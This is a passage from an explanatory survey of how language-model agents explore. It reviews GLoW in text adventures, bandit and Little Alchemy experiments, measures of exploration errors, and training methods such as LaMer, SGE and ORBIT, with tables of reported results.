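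From the chosen state, GLoW makes three attempts of up to 50 moves each. After each one, the model compares the attempts so far and notes which actions helped. The idea comes from the advantage function in reinforcement learning,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and V is the reward it can expect from that state in general. Suppose attempts from the cellar average 40 points, but those in which the agent first picks up a sword average 55. Picking up the sword then has an advantage of 15, even though the game gives no points for it. GLoW's model writes such judgments as text and does not calculate the numbers.

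Kim and Hwang tested GLoW on Jericho, a collection of text adventures. Zork1 has a vocabulary of 697 words and allows commands of up to five words, so there are about 160 trillion possible combinations. All the language-model agents therefore received a list of currently valid commands, though they could also write their own. Earlier studies had reported scores near zero for language models in these games, but with the list, even ReAct reached 48 points on Zork1.

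The agents used GPT-4.1-mini and had 1,000 moves per run. The table shows average scores over three runs. XTX, in the last column, is a version of Go-Explore that trains neural networks during the search and needs 800,000 moves.

| Game | ReAct | IGE | GLoW | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enchanter | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Zork1 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
| Zork3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
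| Deephome | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Balances | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 24.0 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| Detective | 113.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 | 312.2 |
| Temple | 8.7 | 13.7 | 13.0 | – |
| Ztuu | 18.7 | 15.0 | 29.3 | – |

GLoW scored higher than IGE on seven games, the same on one and slightly lower on two. It came close to XTX on several games with a tiny fraction of the moves. Kim and Hwang report in *Dual-scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-exploration Problems* that GLoW beat XTX on five of six difficult games when it used the larger GPT-4.1.

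The table is also an independent test of IGE, which did far better than ReAct on Deephome and Detective but no better on Zork1, Balances, Pentari or Ztuu. The conditions may not have suited IGE. Lu and colleagues had allowed at most ten moves after each return to the archive, but Kim and Hwang allowed 50, so IGE could return only about 20 times per run.

Kim and Hwang checked whether the model already knew the games by asking it for routes between locations without showing it any gameplay. It answered fewer than 20 percent of these questions correctly for every game, and 11 percent for Zork1, so it had evidently not memorised the maps. But the check covered only navigation, and the model may still have known from published guides that a player in Zork1 needs a lamp and a sword.

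GLoW's ablations show that separate drops can add up to too little as well as too much, even within the same system.

| Version | Ludicorp | Deephome |
|---|---|---|
| Full GLoW | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| No comparison of attempts | 54.7 | 56.7 |
| No written analysis | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| No stored attempts | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| None of the three | 22.0 | 56.0 |

On Ludicorp, removing each of the three parts separately lowers the score by a total of 39.8 points, but removing all three together lowers it by 51.7. The parts seem able to substitute for one another there, perhaps because the model can work out from a stored attempt what is missing from its notes. On Deephome, the separate drops total 49.3 points, but removing all three together lowers the score by only 19. The exact sums aren't very reliable, because each version had only three runs and scores on Deephome varied by more than 20 points between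 runs.

Kim and Hwang also chose how many attempts GLoW makes per state. They tried one to five on six of the ten games and settled on three because it worked best overall. With one attempt, the score on Ludicorp fell from 73.7 to 34.0. Because they chose the number using some of the test games, the reported results may be somewhat better than the same settings would achieve on new games.

Choosing which state to return to remained a weak point even with the additional memory. In Zork1, the model tended to return to safe early positions when deeper but riskier ones were available. In Deephome, the agent solved a puzzle that was needed to solve several others, then went back to exploring familiar areas. Kim and Hwang conclude that the model judges a state's value well when the benefit is a few steps away but poorly when it depends on a longer chain of events.

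## 2024 to 2026: Language models tested as explorers without an archive

Intelligent Go-Explore gave GPT-4 an archive, a list of actions already tried and the ability to reload any state. If most of the directedness comes from a model's weights, the model should also explore well with much less support. From 2024 on, several research groups tested this with scaffolds that do little more than show the model the task and the results so far, then carry out its next choice.

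### Five buttons and a running loss

The simplest such test is the multi-armed bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each with a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward of 1 instead of 0, and sees only the result of the button it presses. It has to divide its presses between the button that looks best and the ones it knows little about.

Researchers score the agent by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not pressing the best button every time:

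R = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Here T is the number of presses, μ* is the best button's chance of paying, and μ_t is the chance for the button pressed at step t. If one of five buttons pays 60 percent of the time and the others pay 40 percent, an agent that presses at random has an average regret of 16 after 100 presses. An agent that always presses the same wrong button does worse, with a regret of 20.

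A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button the score

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. It then presses the button with the highest score. After 100 presses on three buttons, the scores might look like this:

| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
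| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

UCB presses C, which has the worst average, because ten presses are weak evidence. If C keeps giving a reward about 40 percent of the time, its bonus shrinks, and after 12 more presses B has the highest score. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the standard result that UCB's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of presses, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the long run.

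The greedy algorithm has no bonus. It presses each button once, then always picks the one with the highest average reward. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and another button does, the algorithm may never press the best button again.

### The one prompt that worked

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the five buttons with payoffs of 60 and 40 percent. They varied the prompt in five ways, with two options each, for a total of 32 designs. The task was about either buttons or online advertisements, and the prompt either included a hint to balance exploration and exploitation or left it out. The history was either a raw list of results or a summary with each button's count and average. The model answered with either one button or a probability for each, and it either reasoned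 in writing first or answered directly.

The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and a repeated instruction to reason. The most common fault was what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure, where after some point the agent never presses the best button again. The table shows how often this happened in the second half of 100 presses, with ten runs for each GPT-4 version.

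| Version | Runs that never pressed the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| UCB | 2% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, hint only | 70% |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 30% |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% |

When GPT-4 answered with probabilities, it had the opposite problem. It kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and never narrowed them down.

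Adding only the summary to the basic prompt did not help. GPT-4 picked the button with the highest average 99 percent of the time, so it behaved almost exactly like the greedy algorithm. It had an accurate record but didn't account for how little evidence some of the averages were based on.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested the successful prompt with a raw list instead of the summary, this time with 200 presses and 40 runs per version. Suffix failures rose from 3 to 12 percent, a difference of about four runs that could be due to chance. The raw-list version had the higher median reward, but the researchers still count it as a failure because a run that has abandoned the best button cannot recover however long it continues. That is a good reason to prefer the summary, but the evidence that the summary has an effect of its own is weak.

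With five buttons, the code only has to compute ten numbers. In a more complex world, someone has to decide what to count, which is the difficulty Go-Explore's programmers had in defining its cells.

### What newer models do

The models in that study are now several generations old. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) later added GPT-5 models to a test of one part of the problem, in which each model was given a finished list of results and asked which button had the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly, especially when the list was long. These errors partly explain why the two older models had failed on bandits with a raw history.

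Harris and Slivkins also made the task harder by having each button's payoff depend on numbers that changed from round to round. The GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression, a simple statistical method, did better than all of them. Linear regression also did best on a text version in which the payoffs did not follow a straight line.

A model can read results correctly and still not look for new ones. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes tests in which DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two equally good buttons and almost always pressed the same one first. At low-randomness settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after 3 percent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent.

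JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found the same tendency in larger searches. In one of their tasks, the agent opens nodes in a branching tree to find the highest hidden reward. Some branches start with high rewards that soon level off, while others start low and keep rising. When allowed to open 36 nodes, GPT-5 without its reasoning mode reached 58 percent of the maximum reward. A few lines of code that picked nodes at random, with a preference for those below a high reward, reached 94 percent. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5-mini, which reached 67 percent without it and 53 percent with a medium amount.

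The researchers designed both the traps and the competing code, so the code may have suited the task unusually well. Another result doesn't depend on that comparison: splitting the budget among several separate attempts and keeping the best result improved the models' performance. The researchers also proved that splitting cannot help an ideal searcher on these tasks. It presumably helped the models because a new attempt isn't tied to earlier choices.

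### Names that help and names that mislead

The buttons in these tests have no meaning, so a model can't use the kind of knowledge that made GPT-4 useful in Minecraft. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) restores some meaning by naming the options. The three options were named either "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" or random strings such as "f4tjo5". A misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst options. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always the best option) to 1 (always the worst).

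| | Helpful names | Random strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random strings as names, two of the three models did about as well as UCB. But the test was easy, because each option always paid the same amount and the prompt included the average for each one, so a model only had to try each option once. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo often didn't try all three. In the clothing recommendation task, OLMo chose the worst option every time. Negative payoffs made the models explore much more, perhaps because a loss conflicts with what a good name suggests.

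The knowledge in the weights therefore reduces how much a model explores, which helps when the knowledge is right. This knowledge is most useful when there are far too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins had language models suggest a short list of candidates, then ran UCB on that list for 1,000 rounds. One task was to recommend films from a collection of 1,682 to each of 943 people, whose ratings determined the rewards. With ten candidates, the total reward was 735 for Mistral-7B, 672 for Qwen-2.5 and 570 for films picked at random. With 19 candidates, the total was over 675 for both models, compared with 617 for one random film from each genre.

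In another task, GPT-4o read a research paper's summary and suggested titles, which were rewarded for similarity to the real title. For experimental particle physics, five suggestions scored 0.83, while five titles that a search program picked from other papers scored 0.52. But a single suggestion from GPT-4o already scored 0.81, so the result mostly shows that its first guess was good.

In both tasks, the weights determined what was worth trying, and ordinary code decided how often to try each candidate and kept the results.

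### Simple worlds and changing ones

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested whether models choose informative experiments. In their Feature World, objects differ in features such as colour and shape, and one hidden feature, such as being blue, earns a reward. A good experimenter picks objects whose colour and shape are both untested, because each failure then rules out two possibilities. The researchers gave each model only as many steps as an ideal searcher could need.

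Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models matched the ideal searcher or came very close. When the reward depended on a combination of properties, such as being both blue and a cube, most models did much worse. GPT-4o was no better than random once there were more than seven colours, but Gemini 2.5 Pro remained nearly ideal.

Their other test, Alchemy, requires an agent to learn over a longer period. The agent dips stones in potions to make them more valuable, and hidden rules determine what each potion does. The rules stay the same for ten trials, so an agent that learns them early can score more later. Without help, no model improved significantly over the ten trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't partly because it already did well in the first trial.

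Sawyer and colleagues then prompted the models to summarize what they had observed after each trial, and every model except o4-mini improved significantly. Each model wrote its own summary, whereas in Krishnamurthy's bandit test code had calculated it. The information was already in the prompt, so the models could evidently extract it but did not reliably do so unless asked.

In another experiment, the rules changed halfway through without warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered their earlier scores with summaries and some background information about the game. Without either, their scores fell sharply and stayed low. GPT-4o had learned the original rules well, but after the change it did no better than a simple memoryless strategy.

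### Little Alchemy 2 and thinking too fast

In the computer game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave four language models 500 attempts each and compared their results with records from 29,493 human players.

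| Player | Elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The comparison favours the models, because the average person made only about 159 attempts. GPT-4o therefore explored even less efficiently than the table suggests. The high score of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, is also hard to interpret, because players have published the game's recipes online and o1 may have memorised some of them.

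Pan and colleagues then estimated how strongly two considerations influenced each player's choices. One is uncertainty, which they calculate as

U = √(ln T / (n + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and n is the number that used a given element. This is close to UCB's bonus and needs only a count. The other is empowerment, meaning how many further discoveries an element is likely to make possible. The element "human" leads to 83 others, for example, while "alien" leads to one. Estimating this requires some knowledge of what the words mean.

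Uncertainty influenced the choices of most models, but empowerment had almost no effect on them. Empowerment clearly affected human choices and affected o1's even more. Adding randomness to the other models' answers made them repeat fewer old combinations but did not improve their choice of new ones, most of which failed.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through 80 layers in sequence. These small networks re-express a layer's activity using only a few active units at a time, which makes individual units easier to interpret. The unit that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), the unit that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1, and the unit that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72 (correlation 0.55). Pan and colleagues conclude that the model chooses before it has processed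 what an element could lead to.

The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it. When the researchers switched off the empowerment unit, empowerment affected the model's choices even less than before. That unit is in layer 72, so the choice could not have been final in layer 1. Switching off the uncertainty unit made most answers invalid, so that unit probably does something more basic than track novelty.

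Written reasoning could help with the problem they describe, because a model can write down what it works out in its late layers, and its early layers can then process that text. Pan and colleagues found that a DeepSeek reasoning model repeatedly went over combinations and past attempts, while GPT-4o's reasoning was much shorter. They could not inspect the layers of o1 because OpenAI has not released its weights.

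### Telling two kinds of error apart

An agent can score low on such tasks because it failed to find what it needed or because it failed to use what it had found, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these errors using the agent's moves, without examining its reasoning or comparing it with a single correct route.

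Their agent walks around a grid, seeing only where it can go next. Some cells contain tasks, and a task may require others to be complete first. The tasks have meaningless names such as "YK2A", so the model can't guess their order. If the agent finds task B, then completes task A, which B depends on, it can go back and complete B. At every step, code works out which destinations would be useful:

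| Situation | Useful destinations | A mistake counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells are available | The ready tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells are available | Both | Both kinds of error |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule misses an agent that paces back and forth in a corridor with unvisited cells at both ends, because each step brings it closer to one end. The code therefore also keeps a score for the moves since the agent last made progress:

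S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of loops the agent has closed, e counts every use of a connection beyond the second, and n counts every visit to a cell beyond the second. The first two uses and visits don't count because even an ideal explorer may have to walk down a dead end and back. When there are several useful destinations, a move that increases S is an error. An agent that paces between two cells makes its first error on the third step.

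Park and colleagues tested 13 models. Exploration errors, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success rates, and exploitation errors for only 0.6 percent. The task's design partly explains this, because an agent that never finds the necessary cells cannot finish and has few chances to misuse what it knows. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, so weak exploration is not a fixed limitation of language models. Gemini kept visiting new cells late in a run, while Claude tended to head straight for known targets.

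Small changes to the scaffold had large effects on weaker models. One sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its success rate from 63 to 80 percent, while a sentence favouring exploitation lowered it to 50 percent. In another experiment, the scaffold gave the model an organized record of visited cells, unvisited cells and the state of each task, all of which the model could have worked out from its history.

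| | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 with the record | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with the record | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |

The sizes of the errors are less certain than their direction. In the experiment with the added sentences, Park and colleagues report an exploration error of only 0.123 for GPT-4.1 with the basic prompt, at the same success rate.

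### Judging and record-keeping

These results suggest that exploration depends on at least two abilities: judging what is worth trying and keeping track of what has been tried. UCB keeps perfect records but treats a promising film title the same as a random string. GPT-4 could suggest good operations in the Game of 24, yet solved only a third of the puzzles when Lu and colleagues removed its list of earlier attempts.

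Besides adding the record, Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless task names with steps in cooking pasta, so that the models could use general knowledge. GPT-4.1's success rate on these maps rose from 15 to 45 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had improved greatly with the record, stayed at 25 percent. With the meaningful names, it made fewer exploitation errors but more exploration errors.

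The two abilities can also come from different places. Code can keep the record, as in the bandit test, or the scaffold can prompt the model to write one, as in Alchemy. A strong enough model can reconstruct simple statistics from a raw history, as GPT-5-mini did. To judge an option it has never tried, an agent needs knowledge from beyond its history. In these tests, that knowledge came from the model's weights or from a person who wrote it into the prompt or the code.

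*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability to choose experiments separately from the ability to interpret their results. The test uses four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The player makes 2 to 15 presses, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and is scored only on the final guess about which button is different. The researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have guessed correctly from the player's own presses. The difference between that score and the best possible score is due to poor presses, and any further loss in the player's actual score is due to poor use of the evidence.

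Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor presses by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model lost more than people did through its choice of presses, and the difference was significant in all but one case.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports a similar gap. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their written reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to rarer or more novel choices. The study attributes this to a lack of ability, since the models did try to carry out their plans. The models could plan to explore on their own, but they needed an external tool that estimated uncertainty to identify which options were unexplored. When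 they could use this tool, their choices began to match their stated intentions.

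## 2025 to 2026: Training language models to explore

The tests without an archive used off-the-shelf models, many of which explored well only when a scaffold kept records for them or prompted them to summarize. From 2025 on, several research groups tried to train these habits into the models' weights. If the training works, a model should explore better in the same plain loop, without an archive or special instructions.

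### How training on tasks can narrow an agent

Many of these groups used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program then computes each attempt's advantage,

A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes the actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

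This kind of training also favours acting early. An attempt that fails but reveals where the key is gets the same reward of 0 as one that spends every move walking into a wall. Looking around is rewarded only if it leads to success before the attempt ends, so a model that already has a fairly good guess usually does best to act on it.

Researchers look for narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics beat their original versions when k was small, but that the original versions overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found narrowing in agents too. They let models explore simulated worlds without a task. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5 percent of the important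 places, objects and actions before GRPO training on tasks, and 18.8 percent afterward.

Narrowing isn't inevitable, however. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts, then counted the different search sequences it made in 64 attempts at each question. GRPO raised the average from 40.1 to 45.5. Training the model to imitate expert solutions to the same practice questions reduced it to 14.7.

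### Ten kinds of guessing game

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten kinds of text task that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship, Wordle and a murder mystery. The model made 20 attempts at most of the practice tasks, at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, so that the attempts would vary. For each task, the researchers paired the successful attempt that took the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They first trained the model to imitate the better attempts, then to prefer the better attempt in each pair.

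Training on all ten kinds of task raised the average success rate by 47 percent relative to its original value. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left out one kind of task, trained on the other nine and tested on the missing one. When they left out the bandit task, in which the model presses buttons 20 times and then names the best one, success on it rose from 42.25 to 62.25 percent, though they measured this on a single bandit problem. On Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code, the model hardly improved.

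The model was trained only on its own attempts, with no examples from a better explorer. Training made the behaviour in its better attempts more common, and the researchers acknowledge that the method would work less well with a weaker starting model. In a further experiment, they used UCB, the bandit formula, to decide which difficulty level of twenty questions to practise next, which raised success by 1.4 percentage points over picking at random. Training changed the model's weights so that it asked questions better, while code still directed the choice of practice, as in OMNI.

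### LaMer: credit for a useful failure

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed how training assigns credit. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task, called episodes, and stops at the first success. After a failure, the scaffold prompts the model to write down what went wrong and what to do next. It then puts this reflection and a record of the attempt into the next prompt. An action at step t of episode n gets credit for

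G = g_t(n) + γ g(n+1) + γ² g(n+2) + …

where g_t(n) is the reward from the rest of that episode, g(n+1) is the reward from the whole of the next one, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Training over many tasks in this way is called meta-reinforcement learning, because the model learns how to learn within a task.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a maze, with a reward of 10 for reaching the exit. It can be greedy and run for the most likely door, which works 30 percent of the time and reveals nothing useful when it fails. Or it can use the first attempt to look down every corridor, which lowers its chance of getting out on that attempt to 10 percent but raises its chance on the second to 90 percent.

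| First attempt | Expected reward, first attempt | Expected reward, second attempt | Total if γ = 0 | Total if γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 0.7 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.1 | 3 | 4.26 |
| Looking around | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 0.9 × 10 × 0.9 = 8.1 | 1 | 5.86 |

The factors of 0.7 and 0.9 appear because the second attempt happens only if the first fails. With no credit across attempts (γ = 0), being greedy is worth three times as much as looking around. The two are equal when γ is one third, and above that looking around is worth more. Jiang and colleagues used a reward of 10 and normally set γ to 0.6, so a failed first attempt followed by a success earned a credit of 6, whereas ordinary training would have given it 0.

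They trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table shows success rates in percent. Its figures for ordinary training come from the best of four methods, which used as many episodes per update as LaMer.

| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
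| LaMer, one attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Ordinary training, up to three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary training with LaMer's memory, up to three attempts | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, up to three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's model did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, as expected from the maze example. In Sokoban, the player can see everything, so the gain there must come from revising a bad plan, not from uncovering information.

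The fourth row best shows where the change occurred. The models in the last two rows could both consult earlier attempts and reflections, but LaMer scored 8 to 15 points higher because of its weights. With the untrained model, the loop helped very little: Reflexion, which also prompts a model to reflect between attempts, reached 12.1, 9.8 and 3.5 percent after three attempts, about the same as simple prompting. Training therefore moved the ability to use a second chance into the weights, but the scaffold still restarts the game, prompts for the reflection and stores it.

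It isn't clear how much the written reflections explain what the model does next. In one published MineSweeper reflection, the model recommends a cell because it isn't next to any opened cell, then says the same cell is next to an opened cell marked 2. Still, the reflections affected performance. Sokoban success fell to 34.8 percent when the memory contained only records of past moves, and all three scores were slightly higher with reflections alone than with both.

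*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed the reflection step. Its method, ORBIT, also gives the model three attempts, but the scaffold does nothing more than keep the full transcript in the prompt, and the reward is the number of successes. After failing a maze twice, the trained model listed in its reasoning where each attempt had got stuck, then took a new route. It had been instructed to use information from earlier episodes, but not to write such a list. *MAGE* (2026), a related method for games against other agents, bases the reward on the final episode.

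### Strategy-Guided Exploration: varying the plan

LaMer helps when a failure is informative, but it doesn't directly solve the problem of groups where every attempt fails. Raising the temperature for everything the model writes may not help either, because the attempts can differ in ways that don't matter. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated phone, where the agent has to open a menu to change a file's type. In 16 ordinary samples, the model tapped slightly different points on the file extension, where tapping has no effect.

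Their method, SGE, varies the plan instead. With the settings for programming tasks, a training round works like this:

1. With a probability of 25 percent, the program adds a failed strategy for the same task to the prompt and tells the model to criticise and improve on it. Otherwise, with a probability of 10 percent, it adds a successful one as inspiration.
2. The model writes a strategy at a temperature of 1.2.
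3. The model writes the rest of its answer, including the action, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. The program carries out the action. When the attempt ends, it stores the strategies in a list of successes or a list of failures, each limited to 32 entries.
5. GRPO updates the weights.

On the phone, the taps now spread over the whole dialogue box, and one of them opened the menu.

Szot and colleagues trained separate models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for four environments. The table shows success rates in percent on tasks not in the training set.

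| | Untrained | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone control (AndroidWorld) | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household robot (LangR) | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Calling app functions (AppWorld) | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The GRPO models were also prompted to write a strategy before acting, which made little difference by itself. The gain came from making the strategies more varied and reusing old ones. Reusing failed strategies helped more than reusing successful ones.

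The lists of strategies work like a small archive, except that they hold ideas where Go-Explore's archive holds states. The finished model runs without the lists, but that doesn't show that it has learned to explore. It may mostly have learned the solutions that the lists helped it find, as Go-Explore's final network did. Extra attempts kept raising the success rate of SGE's models and helped the models trained with GRPO much less, which is some evidence that SGE's models learned more than particular solutions.

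### Look Before You Leap: a reward for seeing the room

Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration directly. They define exploration checkpoint coverage as

ECC = checkpoints the agent has discovered / all checkpoints in the environment

A program builds the list of checkpoints from the simulator's internal data. The checkpoints include places the agent can reach, objects it can use and actions that work on those objects. Simple text matching determines whether an agent has found each one, so no language model has to judge. The method needs a simulator whose contents a program can read, and people still decide what counts as a discovery, as they did when they defined Go-Explore's cells.

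The researchers used three text worlds: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments), and TextCraft (crafting items). Agents had up to 100 steps to explore without a task. GPT-4.1 covered 49.3 percent of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5 percent, so not all language models explored as narrowly as the small ones.

Ye and colleagues trained models on five task attempts for every attempt at free exploration. They rewarded the task attempts for success and the exploration for coverage. In one test after training, the agent started the task immediately. In the other, it explored before it knew the task and wrote notes, which the scaffold inserted into the task prompt. These are Qwen3-4B's average success rates in percent.

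| Training | Task immediately | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Exploring first lowered the untrained model's score, presumably because its notes had too little detail to be useful. It raised the score of the model trained on both tasks and exploration by only 2.3 points, and that model had extra steps to look around. Without any exploration phase, training on both scored 3.3 points higher than training on tasks alone. Among failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4 to 24.9 percent, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from 0 to 20.1 percent.

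In one kitchen, the agent had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. The model trained on both exploration and tasks used its notes and finished in seven steps. The model trained only on tasks eventually found the mug, but used its last moves repeating the command to cool it while away from the fridge.

In one of the two tests, the scaffold includes an exploration phase before the task, and the model gets a long prompt with instructions to try different actions and trust what it observes. In the other, the agent starts on the task immediately, so its extra checking and recovery must come from the weights.

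### Does the habit carry over to new places?

A model that has memorised its training worlds could look like a good explorer in them. Ye and colleagues tested for this in ALFWorld by moving objects, closing previously open containers and adding distracting objects. Every model did worse, but the one trained on both tasks and exploration declined less than the one trained only on tasks. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model trained with a reward for exploring, whose success hardly changed in unfamiliar ALFWorld scenes.

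Jiang and colleagues trained on four types of ALFWorld chore and tested on two others. On cooling an object and putting it away, LaMer reached 81.0 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for ordinary training. On a chore with two objects, it reached 50.2 percent, compared with 36.0 percent. Cooling is similar to heating, though, which was one of the training chores. *State2State* (2026) found that practice in ScienceWorld helped with later training in ALFWorld, but those worlds also work in similar ways. The model practised reaching target states collected beforehand, and acting at random collected better targets than a strong language model did.

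ORBIT provides the hardest test. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, then tested it on mazes and Mastermind, which were left out of this training. The first two columns show success rates on the third attempt. The last column shows how many new states the agent visited on its second attempt after failing the first.

| | Maze | Mastermind | New states after a failure |
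|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22% | 27% | 1.64 |
| Ordinary training on the same games | 45% | 21% | 4.11 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 |

Mastermind resembles Wordle, since both involve guessing a hidden sequence from feedback. But ordinary training on Wordle and the other games lowered the Mastermind score, so the resemblance can't explain ORBIT's gain by itself. Mazes are less like anything in the training set. There, ordinary training accounts for 23 of the 33 points gained, and for most of the increase in new states as well. So task training made this agent explore more widely, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found. (The counts of new states aren't strictly comparable, because each model failed on a different set of tasks.)

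Training can therefore produce exploration that works in unfamiliar games, at least small ones. ORBIT's mazes allowed nine moves per attempt. None of these studies tested whether this exploration still works in a world that takes thousands of moves to explore, which is where Go-Explore needed its archive.

### New ability or old knowledge

Training may only bring out exploration that the model already learned in pretraining. A similar doubt arose about Voyager in Minecraft, and *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) raises it for any agent that improves at a familiar task through experience.

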